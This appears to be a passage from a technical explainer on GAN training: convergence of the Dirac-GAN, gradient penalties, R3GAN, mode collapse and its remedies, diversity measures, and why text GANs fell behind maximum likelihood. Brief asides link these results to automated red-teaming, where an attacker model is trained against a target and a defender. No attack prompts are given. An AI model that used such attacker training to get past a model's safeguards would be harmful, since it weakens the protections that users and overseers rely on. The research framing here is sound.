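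In the Dirac-GAN, the non-saturating loss leaves the eigenvalues at $\pm i/2$. Mescheder and colleagues found that the curvature of the logarithms pulls the players inward, but so weakly that their distance from equilibrium falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, even with infinitely small steps. With simultaneous steps of size $h$, this pull balances the outward drift at a distance of about $\sqrt{2h}$. At $h=0.1$, the players end up circling the equilibrium indefinitely at a distance of about 0.45.

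The Wasserstein loss replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes its maximum value, $\log 2$, whenever two distributions don't overlap, so in the Dirac-GAN it is the same at $\theta=0.001$ as at $\theta=1000$. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, which in the Dirac-GAN is $|\theta|$. Measuring it requires keeping the discriminator's slope within a fixed limit, usually 1. The best discriminator is then a line of slope $1$ or $-1$, which gives the generator a gradient of the same size whether it is near the target or far away. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) concluded that engineers can and should train this discriminator to optimality.

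The original method limited the slope by clipping every weight to a small range. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\|\nabla_x D\|-1)^2$, at random points between real and generated samples. This version, WGAN-GP, pulls the slope toward 1, whereas R1 and R2 pull it toward 0.

### Which methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues sorted the methods of the time by whether they converge when training starts near equilibrium. In the table, "no" means a counterexample exists, so some runs with that method may still converge.

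| Method | What it adds to the loss or data | Data fill the space | Data on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | nothing | yes | no |
| Wasserstein GAN | a limit on the slope | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | a pull toward slope 1 | no | no |
| DRAGAN | a pull toward a set nonzero slope near real data | yes | no |
| Instance noise | random noise on every sample | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimisation | a cost on the size of both players' gradients | yes | yes |
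| R1 or R2 | a pull toward slope 0 | yes | yes |

In the Dirac-GAN, instance noise with variance $\sigma^2$ gives exactly the same eigenvalues as a gradient penalty with $\gamma=\sigma^2/2$. In large networks, consensus optimisation can create new resting points that are not equilibria of the game.

The Wasserstein GAN fails because the discriminator's best slope jumps between $-1$ and $1$ as $\theta$ passes through the target at 0. A discriminator that takes a fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate can't make that jump. Close to the equilibrium, its slope is well within the limit, so the limit has no effect and the two players are again playing the game $xy$.

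WGAN-GP fails more directly, because its penalty pushes the slope toward $1$ or $-1$, while the slope at equilibrium is 0. This push stays the same size however close the players get to equilibrium, so their steps don't shrink to zero, as convergence would require.

Both proofs assume a fixed number of steps and a fixed learning rate. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that a Wasserstein GAN might converge if its discriminator stayed exactly optimal. They also found that WGAN-GP worked well on CIFAR-10, with either one or five discriminator steps per generator step. The training may have circled the equilibrium too closely to affect image quality, or it may have found one of the bowl-shaped solutions. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, R1 gave higher inception scores than WGAN-GP on the same networks, and training without a penalty quickly collapsed. *Image Generation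 Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, likewise reports that Wasserstein GANs are not guaranteed to converge, while added noise and zero-centred penalties guarantee local convergence.

Another proposal was to give the two players different learning rates. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proved convergence to a local Nash equilibrium when the discriminator learns on a faster time scale than the generator. The proof requires that the discriminator settle at a best response to any fixed generator. The Dirac-GAN has no such response when $\theta$ is not 0, because a steeper line always scores better. Mescheder and colleagues tried two learning rates on it and saw no sign of convergence, as one would expect from $xy$, where unequal learning rates change only the length of a cycle.

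A penalty gives the discriminator the best response it lacked, because the penalty grows as its line gets steeper. With the penalty in place, making the discriminator learn $r$ times as fast as the generator stops the oscillation once $r$ reaches $1/\gamma^2$. For $\gamma=0.2$, which left a slow spiral in the earlier table, a discriminator 25 times as fast is enough.

### R3GAN

In the following years the StyleGAN series, the best-known family of image GANs, used the non-saturating loss with R1, along with a long list of tricks whose effects nobody fully understood. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argued that a better loss makes the tricks unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, uses a loss from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which scores each generated sample relative to a real one:

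$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,x}\left[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\right]$$

The discriminator adds both R1 and R2 to the paired loss. Under the ordinary loss, the generator can do well by moving all its samples just across a single boundary. Pairing each generated sample with a real one creates a comparison near every part of the data. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the paired loss has no local minimum where the generator misses some of the data.

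But pairing does not stop the cycling. In the Dirac-GAN the real sample always scores 0, so the paired loss is $f(\psi\theta)$ and the eigenvalues are again $\pm i/2$. Huang and colleagues prove that the paired loss without penalties can fail to converge, for example when the data concentrate near a point. They also extend the 2018 theorem, showing that with either R1 or R2 every relevant eigenvalue has a negative real part, so training converges locally.

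In practice, one penalty wasn't enough, even though the theorem requires only one. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common kinds. The last column measures how far the generator's output is from an even mix of these kinds.

| Loss | Kinds produced (of 1,000) | KL divergence from an even mix |
|---|---|---|
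| Ordinary, R1 only | diverged | – |
| Paired, R1 only | diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's slope exploded at generated samples. Varying the strength of the R1 penalty on the paired loss from 0.1 to 100 made no difference. The Dirac-GAN can't reproduce this failure because its discriminator is a straight line, so if it is flat at the real data, it is flat everywhere. A deep network can be flat at the real images and very steep away from them, where the generated images are early in training. The theorem applies only near the equilibrium, where real and generated samples coincide.

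Once training was stable, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's tricks and rebuilt its networks, testing each stage on FFHQ, a set of photographs of faces, at 256×256 pixels. In short runs, StyleGAN2 had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 7.52. Removing the tricks raised this to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern network designs lowered it to 7.05. Most of the gain in image quality therefore came from the new architecture, which the more stable loss had made possible.

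When trained to convergence, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It reached 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. EDM, a diffusion model, scored slightly worse on ImageNet, at 2.23, and needs 79 passes through its network per image, while R3GAN needs one. StyleGAN-XL scored better than both, at 1.52, but it uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which can lower the FID without improving the images.

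On StackedMNIST, the full model produced all 1,000 kinds with a divergence of 0.029, compared with 940 kinds and 0.42 for StyleGAN2. Recall estimates how much of the real data's variety the generator covers. R3GAN's recall was 0.49 on the 256×256 faces, above StyleGAN2's 0.43, and 0.59 on ImageNet, slightly below the roughly 0.63 typical of diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

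### After R3GAN

The paired loss with both penalties was soon used outside image generation. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), a reinforcement-learning study, used it for its GAN baseline and weakened the penalties tenfold over training. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 for one-step generation on ImageNet at 256×256 with a different training principle, so generating an image in a single network pass is no longer an advantage unique to GANs.

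Stable Diffusion XL is a text-to-image diffusion model that builds a picture over many steps. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a copy of it to produce a picture in one step, using only a non-saturating GAN loss with a gradient penalty on the discriminator. The one-step model reached an FID of 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the original.

In that system, a frozen vision network extracts features from each image, and a random mixing step combines them before they reach the discriminator. When Li and colleagues kept the same mixing throughout training, results improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. The discriminator had adapted to that particular mixing. It separated real from generated images by a margin of about 5.0 with the mixing it had trained on, but by about 0 with a new one. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Data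 augmentation, the standard remedy when a discriminator memorises its training images, lowered it only to 14.38.

The remaining improvement comes from a new form of R1. This discriminator gives many scores per image, and Li and colleagues penalise the slope of every score. The usual R1 penalises only the slope of the average score, so slopes of $1$ and $-1$ cancel and the penalty is zero, even though the generator trains on each score separately.

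They penalise the discriminator's slope only at real images, even though R1 alone had failed on StackedMNIST. Their discriminator also has built-in limits on how strongly its layers can amplify a change in the input. These limits apply to generated images too, so they may substitute for R2. Without them, training collapsed even with R1.

Replacing the frozen vision network with a larger version from the same family worsened the FID from 12.08 to 16.33. Li and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the players. Redrawing the mixing reduces this problem but does not solve it.

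## The ring of eight Gaussians: how a generator drops modes

Both $xy$ and the Dirac-GAN have a single target point, but real data have many modes, or regions where the data concentrate, such as the different animals in a set of photographs. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of them. The standard small test comes from *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016). Its data are points in a plane, drawn from eight Gaussian clusters evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.02, so neighbouring centres are about 75 standard deviations apart, with almost no data in between.

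With ordinary training, the generator puts nearly all its points on one cluster at a time and keeps moving from cluster to cluster around the ring.

### Why the generator concentrates

The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator can be a single point, so Metz and colleagues describe each ordinary generator step as a partial collapse toward that point. The discriminator then learns to give that point a low score, so other clusters become more convincing and the generator moves to one of them.

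The order of the two optimisations affects whether the generator drops modes. In the GAN problem, $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$, the discriminator responds to the generator, so a generator that concentrates on one cluster does badly. If the order is reversed, to $\max_D \min_G V(D,G)$, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator and can do as well as possible by producing a single point.

Even the best fixed discriminator, which outputs ½ everywhere, gives the generator no reason to match the data. Gradient training doesn't set the order of the minimization and maximization, but each generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, so training often behaves like the reversed (max-min) problem. An attacker trained against a frozen target model faces only the inner half of that problem, so it has no incentive to look for other attacks once it finds one that works.

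*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) explains why the generator's samples move together. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so similar samples get similar gradients and nothing pushes them apart. Once the samples coincide, the discriminator learns to reject that point, but identical samples get identical gradients, so they all move to a new point together.

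Mode collapse can also leave a lasting gap, where the generator covers several clusters at once but never reaches the others. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) trained larger networks on a similar ring and counted a cluster as covered if at least one of 2,500 samples fell within three standard deviations of its centre. Their ordinary GAN covered 6.3 of the 8 clusters on average, so it wasn't rotating through them one at a time. A gap can last because the generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient at its own samples. The discriminator may give a missing cluster a very high score, but if its output is flat between that cluster and the generator's samples, no gradient moves the samples there.

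Counting the clusters covered at the end of training doesn't show whether the generator covered a missing cluster earlier. Distinguishing rotation among clusters from a lasting gap therefore requires copies of the generator saved during training. Mixing the outputs of those copies fills the gaps left by rotation, but it can't add a cluster that none of them covered.

### Training against past opponents

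*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to two outcomes. The data are 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the generator starts by producing 1 with probability 0.1. The two networks take turns, each moving all the way to its best response to the other.

The best discriminator against the starting generator gives the output 1 a score of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1), about 0.71, and the output 0 a score of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.9), about 0.45. The generator therefore switches to producing only 1s. The next discriminator gives the output 1 a score of 0.2 and the output 0 a score of 1, so the generator switches to producing only 0s. The discriminator then gives the output 1 a score of 1 and the output 0 a score of about 0.43, and the generator returns to 1s. This cycle repeats forever. Every move is optimal, so large steps or poor optimisation don't cause it.

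Fictitious play, a method from game theory, stops this by having each player respond to a mixture of all the opponent's past strategies. For the discriminator, that means comparing the data with the average of all generators so far, $\bar p_n$:

$$D_n(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \bar p_n(x)}$$

Suppose for simplicity that only the discriminator has this memory. It scores 1 above 0 exactly when 1s make up less than a quarter of the average past output. The generator then produces 1s when they have been too rare and 0s when they have been too common. From the same starting point, it settles into a cycle of one round of 1s followed by three rounds of 0s. The average probability of a 1 over the first 100 generators is 0.251.

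In the full method, the generator also trains against past discriminators. Ge and colleagues prove that, with exact best responses, the average of the generators converges to the data distribution and the latest discriminator converges to ½ everywhere. The theorem doesn't cover the latest generator, just as the convergence of the averages in $xy$ doesn't extend to the latest values. In the two-outcome example, the latest generator still produces only one of the two numbers, so a user has to keep the old generators and sample from them to get the right mixture.

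Ge and colleagues' method produced samples on all eight clusters of the ring. For photographs, they kept only five past copies of each network because memory was limited. On CIFAR-10, the method's inception score was 6.63, compared with a published 6.16 for the same type of GAN, an early convolutional design called DCGAN. They also report 6.72 for their own reproduction of DCGAN, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

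Metz and colleagues had already tried training the generator on the ring against an ensemble of past discriminators, but stability did not visibly improve. When they spaced the saved discriminators further apart in time, training became less stable, and the generator's points eventually left the plotted area. They suggest that an old discriminator is accurate only where it was trained, and that the generator can exploit its mistakes elsewhere because the old discriminator no longer learns.

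The results differ, possibly because Ge and colleagues also train each new discriminator on the output of past generators. In the two-outcome example, this extra training is enough to correct the average. For language models, the closest equivalent is a defender that keeps training on old attacks, rather than an attacker that faces a population of defenders.

Salimans and colleagues proposed historical averaging, which resembles fictitious play but takes less computation. It penalizes the squared distance between a network's current weights and the average of its past weights. This found the equilibrium in small games where gradient descent circled, but it only keeps a player's weights close to their past average and doesn't train the player against past opponents.

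### Changing what the generator gains by concentrating

Unrolling, Metz and colleagues' own remedy, makes the generator take the discriminator's next moves into account. Before each generator step, the program simulates $K$ discriminator steps, which turn the weights $\theta_D$ into $\theta_D^K$. It then scores the generator against the simulated discriminator:

$$f_K(\theta_G,\theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G,\ \theta_D^K(\theta_G,\theta_D)\big)$$

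The generator's gradient has two parts. The first is the usual gradient, with the discriminator held fixed at its simulated position. The second accounts for how the simulated discriminator would change if the generator changed. If the generator moves more samples to one cluster, the simulated discriminator lowers its score there, so the generator gains less from concentrating its samples there. The real discriminator then takes its ordinary step. With $K=10$, the generator quickly spread over the ring and converged to all eight clusters.

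The second part of the gradient matters most when the discriminator is slow. When the generator and discriminator took alternating steps on the ring, three unrolled steps stabilised training with or without the second part. When the generator took five steps for each discriminator step, training stabilised with five unrolled steps if the second part was included, but needed ten without it. The computation per training step grows in proportion to the number of unrolled steps, $K$.

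Minibatch discrimination, from Salimans and colleagues, lets the discriminator compare samples within a batch. For each sample $x_i$, a layer computes learned features $M_i$ and adds up their similarity to those of the other samples:

$$o(x_i) = \sum_j \exp\big(-\|M_i - M_j\|_1\big)$$

The discriminator uses this number, computed for several sets of features, to help classify $x_i$ as real or generated. If the samples in a generated batch are more alike than those in a real batch, the discriminator can detect them by their similarity and give each a low score, even if each looks convincing alone.

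PacGAN does this more simply. Its discriminator receives $m$ samples at once, either all real or all generated, and classifies them together. Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect with data spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator spreads its samples evenly between 0.2 and 1 and produces nothing below 0.2. Another covers the whole range but produces 30% of its samples in the lower half and 70% in the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, meaning that the largest gap between the real and generated probabilities of any set of values is 0.2. A discriminator that receives single samples and uses this distance penalises both generators equally.

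With packs of two, 36% of real pairs contain at least one value below 0.2, while none of the first generator's pairs do. Working out the distances for larger packs gives:

| Samples per pack | Generator that misses a fifth of the range | Generator with uneven halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Packing therefore penalizes a generator more for leaving out part of the data than for producing the data in slightly wrong proportions. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal discriminator.

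Researchers also compared remedies for mode dropping by counting the modes the generator produced on the ring, on a grid of 25 clusters, and on StackedMNIST with a discriminator a quarter or half the size of the generator. The results for unrolled GANs are from Metz and colleagues.

| Method | Ring (of 8) | Grid (of 25) | StackedMNIST, quarter size (of 1,000) | StackedMNIST, half size (of 1,000) |
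|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 79 | 488 |
| Unrolled, 10 steps | – | – | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 264 | 837 |
| Packs of two | 7.9 | 23.8 | 485 | 841 |

Packing did best or tied in every column, but Lin and colleagues trained their StackedMNIST models five times as long as Metz and colleagues did, so the comparison with unrolling isn't exact. With the same networks, minibatch discrimination helped on the grid but hurt on the ring. In another StackedMNIST test with a larger discriminator, packs of two covered all 1,000 kinds in all ten runs, while the ordinary GAN covered 79 and minibatch discrimination covered 25.

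These counts depend heavily on the networks. Metz and colleagues deliberately used small ones because reasonably sized models covered all 1,000 kinds even without unrolling. R3GAN later did the same. For language models, the practical difference between the remedies is that unrolling needs gradients through the opponent's training steps, while packing changes only the scorer's input, so a judge could score several attacks together without those gradients.

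### Measuring lost variety

Counting modes requires a list of known modes, which a set of face photographs doesn't have. A mode that appears once in 26,000 samples also counts as much as one that appears a thousand times. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is better than even. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ equally likely images, a batch of roughly $\sqrt N$ will probably contain a duplicate.

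They draw a batch of $s$ images, have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and check by eye whether any pair is a near-duplicate. Repeating this gives the batch size at which duplicates appear at least half the time, and $s^2$ is then a rough estimate of how many different images the generator can produce. Their theorem supports the test without requiring that all images be equally likely. If some set of $N$ images makes up a share $\rho$ of the output, a batch of $M$ contains a duplicate with probability at least

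$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{M^2\rho}{2N}\right)$$

A generator that produces an enormous variety of images could still fail the test if it produced one of them 10% of the time. Arora and Zhang argue that this repetition would itself be a training failure.

On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, a DCGAN produced duplicates in batches of about 400, which suggests at most 160,000 different faces. Another design, ALI, produced them only in batches of about 1,000, which suggests a million. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the batch size at which duplicates appeared ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for ships and birds. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators hadn't simply memorised the data. Lin and colleagues ran the same test on faces with four discriminator sizes. Across those sizes, batches of 1,024 contained duplicates 42% to 100% of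 the time with an ordinary DCGAN, and 0% to 33% of the time with packs of two.

A generator can also reach every mode and still produce too little variety within each. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) tested this on a continuous ring, which has no separate clusters to miss. With an R1 penalty, recall was 0.948, so the generated samples reached nearly all of the ring. Coverage, which is more sensitive to how evenly samples spread over the data, was only 0.372.

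Their remedy trains an extra network to identify which noise vector produced each sample. If many noise vectors give nearly the same sample, the network can't identify the right one, which raises the generator's loss. This raised coverage on the ring to 0.851. On CIFAR-10 it raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.731 without data augmentation, but only from 0.780 to 0.784 with it. They also report that R3GAN's paired loss did not prevent this kind of collapse on their toy data.

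The training loss can miss all of these failures. At equilibrium the discriminator's loss is $2\ln 2$, about 1.386, and the non-saturating generator loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. Fuge (2025), in *GAN Training Pitfalls*, a set of course notes, compares runs on a ring of Gaussians:

| Run | Discriminator loss | Generator loss | Diversity of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator learns 10 times slower than the generator | 1.370 | 0.731 | 0.343 |
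| Discriminator learns 5 times faster, with a limit on its slope | 1.382 | 0.697 | 4.610 |

Both pairs of losses are close to their equilibrium values, yet the first generator has less than a tenth of the second's diversity. The first generator's discriminator outputs nearly ½ because it has barely learned to tell real samples from generated ones. Attack success rate (ASR) can mislead in a similar way, since an attacker that repeats one successful attack can score as high as one that uses fifty different ones.

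A discriminator that is too small can fail to detect lost variety, even when it is well trained. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, a 2017 theory paper, showed that training can appear successful while the generator's distribution is far from the data. As Arora and Zhang summarise the result, with a discriminator of size $n$, the objective can be within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum even if the generator produces only about $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ different images. In their experiments, the estimated number of different faces the generator produced grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off.

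A stronger check is to train a new discriminator after the generator has finished training. In a version described in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), the discriminator is trained on one part of a held-out set of real images and tested on another part, together with newly generated images. If it can still tell real images from generated ones, the low training loss was misleading. Otherwise, the generator may match the data, or the new discriminator may also be too weak to detect the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this limit for any restricted class of discriminators.

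## SeqGAN and its successors: why text GANs fell behind maximum likelihood

The generators in the earlier cases produce numbers, such as a point's position or a pixel's brightness, which can change by any small amount. Ordinary GAN training relies on such small changes. It doesn't work for a language model because the model produces words, and there is no word slightly closer to "dog" than "cat" is. Text GANs usually use policy gradient instead, which is also how Tava's attacker learns. The discriminator in a text GAN keeps learning, as in an image GAN, but the generator learns only from scores, as an attacker does.

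Text GANs also had a strong competitor. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a language model $G_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, raises the probability that the model gives to each word $y_t$ of a real text, given the real words before it:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log G_\theta(y_t\mid Y_{1:t-1})\right]$$

Maximum likelihood training needs no sampling and no opponent. Its suspected weakness is exposure bias. During training the model continues only real text, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake could lead to more. A GAN generator trains on its own output, which avoids this mismatch. The idea attracted many researchers, and *A Survey on Text Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (de Rosa and Papa, 2022) reviews 35 works from 2016 to 2020.

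### Why the gradient stops at a word

Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox". To sample a word, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "cat" if the number is below 0.5, "dog" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "fox" otherwise. A draw of 0.37 gives "cat", and it still does if training raises the probability of "cat" to 0.51. The derivative of the chosen word with respect to the probabilities is therefore zero, except at the boundaries, where the choice jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the discriminator's gradient by zero, so no gradient reaches the generator.

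The discriminator represents each word as a list of numbers, so it has a gradient with respect to its input. In an image GAN, following that gradient might make a pixel slightly brighter. In text, it would slightly change a word's list of numbers, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN* that probably no word in the vocabulary matches the new list.

But the generator's expected score does change smoothly with its weights. If $D(Y)$ is the discriminator's score for a sentence $Y$, the expected score is

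$$J(\theta) = \sum_Y G_\theta(Y)\,D(Y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 5,700 words, there are about $10^{75}$ sentences of 20 words. Policy gradient rewrites its derivative as an average over samples, using the fact that $\nabla\log G = \nabla G/G$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_Y D(Y)\,\nabla G_\theta(Y) = \sum_Y G_\theta(Y)\,D(Y)\,\nabla\log G_\theta(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G_\theta}\big[D(Y)\,\nabla\log G_\theta(Y)\big]$$

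The generator writes some sentences, the discriminator scores them, and the update makes each sentence more likely in proportion to its score. The update doesn't use the discriminator's derivative, so the same formula works if the score comes from a person, a program or a fixed judge.

Since $\log G_\theta(Y)$ is a sum over words, the update can also give each word its own score:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q(Y_{1:t-1},y_t)\,\nabla\log G_\theta(y_t\mid Y_{1:t-1})\right]$$

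Here $Q(Y_{1:t-1},y_t)$ is the average final score if the generator writes $y_t$ at this point and then finishes the sentence as it normally would.

### Noisy scores and missing rewards

The estimate is right on average, but single samples can be far off. For example, a generator might write 20 words, picking a fitting or an unfitting word with equal probability at each position. The discriminator's score is the share of fitting words. One weight, $\theta_1$, sets the probability that the first word fits, which is $1/(1+e^{-\theta_1})$. Raising $\theta_1$ increases the expected score at a rate of 0.25/20, or 0.0125.

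The slope estimate from one sentence is the sentence's score times +½ if the first word fits and −½ if it doesn't. Most scores are close to ½, so the estimate is usually near +0.25 or −0.25. Its standard deviation is 0.256, about 20 times the true slope. The generator would have to average the estimates from about 420 sentences to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the slope.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, from every score greatly reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities always sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log G_\theta] = \nabla\sum_Y G_\theta(Y) = 0$. In the example, subtracting ½ cuts the number of sentences needed from 420 to 19. The remaining noise comes from the other 19 words, whose random variation affects the score used to update the first word's probability.

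A baseline doesn't help when every sentence in a batch gets the same score. Suppose the discriminator improves until it gives 0 to any sentence with one unfitting word. If only about one sentence in a million scores above 0, then in almost every batch all the scores are 0 and the generator learns nothing. The non-saturating loss helps in an image GAN but not here, because policy gradient never uses the discriminator's slope. Tava's attacker has the same problem when all 16 attacks on a behaviour fail.

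### How SeqGAN trains

SeqGAN first trains its generator, a recurrent network, by maximum likelihood to give it a reasonable starting point. The generator then produces a set of sentences, and the discriminator, a convolutional network, learns to distinguish them from real ones.

After that the two networks alternate. In a generator step, the generator writes a sentence one word at a time. The discriminator can judge only complete sentences, so to value the fifth word, the program keeps the first five words, has the generator finish the sentence $N$ times, and averages the discriminator's scores:

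$$Q(Y_{1:4},y_5) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(Y^{(n)})$$

Each such completion is a rollout. The last word gets the score of the finished sentence. The program then uses these values in a policy-gradient update of the generator. In a discriminator step, the generator writes as many new sentences as there are real ones, and the discriminator trains on both sets for $k$ passes.

Rollouts average out the randomness of later words. With 16 rollouts and a baseline of ½, one sentence in the example above gives an estimate for the first word almost as accurate as the estimate from 19 sentences without rollouts. But this requires about 300 completions per sentence.

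To measure progress exactly, Yu and colleagues replaced real text with sequences from an "oracle", a recurrent network with random weights. The oracle's probabilities show how plausible a generated sequence is. On this score, where lower is better, maximum likelihood got 9.04, policy gradient with BLEU as a fixed reward got 8.95, and SeqGAN got 8.74. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a text also appear in reference texts. On Chinese four-line poems, 70 experts judged 60% of real poems, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the likelihood-trained model's to be human-written, although each group contained only 20 poems.

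Training was sensitive to the balance between the networks. When the generator took many steps per discriminator update, the generator's score improved quickly, but the discriminator fell behind and the rewards it gave became misleading. Updating the discriminator after each generator step made training stable. With too little pretraining, the discriminator was too strong. When likelihood training stopped after 20 passes, the discriminator easily recognised the generator's nearly random output and gave almost every word the same low reward, so the generator improved slowly and erratically.

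### Blended words

Another approach keeps the discriminator's gradient and replaces the sampled word with a blend of words. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced the most common version:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of word $i$, and $g_i$ is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, word $i$ gets the largest weight with probability $\pi_i$. At a low temperature $\tau$, nearly all the weight goes to one word. At a higher temperature, the weight is spread over several words, for example 70% on "cat" and 30% on "dog", and these weights change smoothly with the probabilities. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) applied this method to GANs.

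*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the gradient, though correct for blends of words, is biased for real words. Suppose the discriminator scores "cat" and "dog" at 0.9 each and an even blend at 0.1. The expected score is the same however the generator divides probability between the two words, so the true gradient is zero. The gradient computed from blends still pushes the generator to favor one word, which reduces variety.

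A lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) still describes this trade-off in newer variants of the method. The bias can also build up over a sequence. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), a simulation study, found that the average estimate at temperature 1 drifted further from the true gradient with each time step.

Blending also makes the discriminator's task too easy, because real text consists of whole words or characters. Press, Bar and colleagues (2017) used a similar blend of characters, without the Gumbel noise, in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*. They found that the generator quickly learned to put nearly all the weight in each blend on one character. They trained it without likelihood pretraining, starting with single characters, gradually increasing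 the length to 32, and letting the generator continue real text. In the best version, 88% of the generated words appeared in a held-out text, but only 3.8% of the four-word sequences did.

### Quality and variety

SeqGAN's successors reported steadily better scores. RankGAN rewarded a sentence by ranking it against others, and LeakGAN passed the discriminator's internal features to the generator. But the usual tests measured only quality. A model that repeats one very probable sequence gets an excellent score on the oracle test, and a model that repeats a single good sentence gets a perfect BLEU score.

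*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters by changing only the sampling temperature $\alpha$. Sampling divides the model's score for each word by $\alpha$ before converting the scores to probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescaling. With $\alpha=0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely next word approaches 1. Lowering the temperature gives better sentences but less variety, without further training.

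On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and LeakGAN 7.04. Caccia and colleagues' likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001. At the lowest temperature, it beat every GAN in the comparison while generating the same sequence repeatedly.

They therefore sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. One model is better than another if it has higher quality at every level of variety. They measured quality with BLEU and variety with Self-BLEU, which compares generated sentences with one another, so a high value means little variety. Both scores count only short word sequences. For a broader check of both properties, they used one language model trained on real text to score the generated sentences, and another trained on generated sentences to score real text. The second model predicts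 real text poorly if the generated sentences leave out much of what real text contains.

Because the official implementations of many text GANs collapsed easily, Caccia and colleagues also wrote their own implementation, with improvements from several papers, and tried 300 settings. They trained the maximum-likelihood model with the same code and a sixth as many trials. It gave a better trade-off than all the policy-gradient GANs at every temperature they compared, on both pairs of measures.

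The table gives individual points on a collection of news sentences, using sequences of five words.

| Source of text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model beats LeakGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN has more variety than the likelihood-trained model but much lower quality, so comparing one point from each doesn't show which is better. The full temperature curve shows that the likelihood-trained model is better, because it still has higher quality when its temperature is raised to match SeqGAN's variety.

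BLEU remains a weak measure of quality even when paired with Self-BLEU. When Caccia and colleagues matched the BLEU score of real news, the generated sentences were often incoherent. They had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real text to get consistently good sentences. This is why the broader measures matter, although a measure based on language models may favour models trained as language models.

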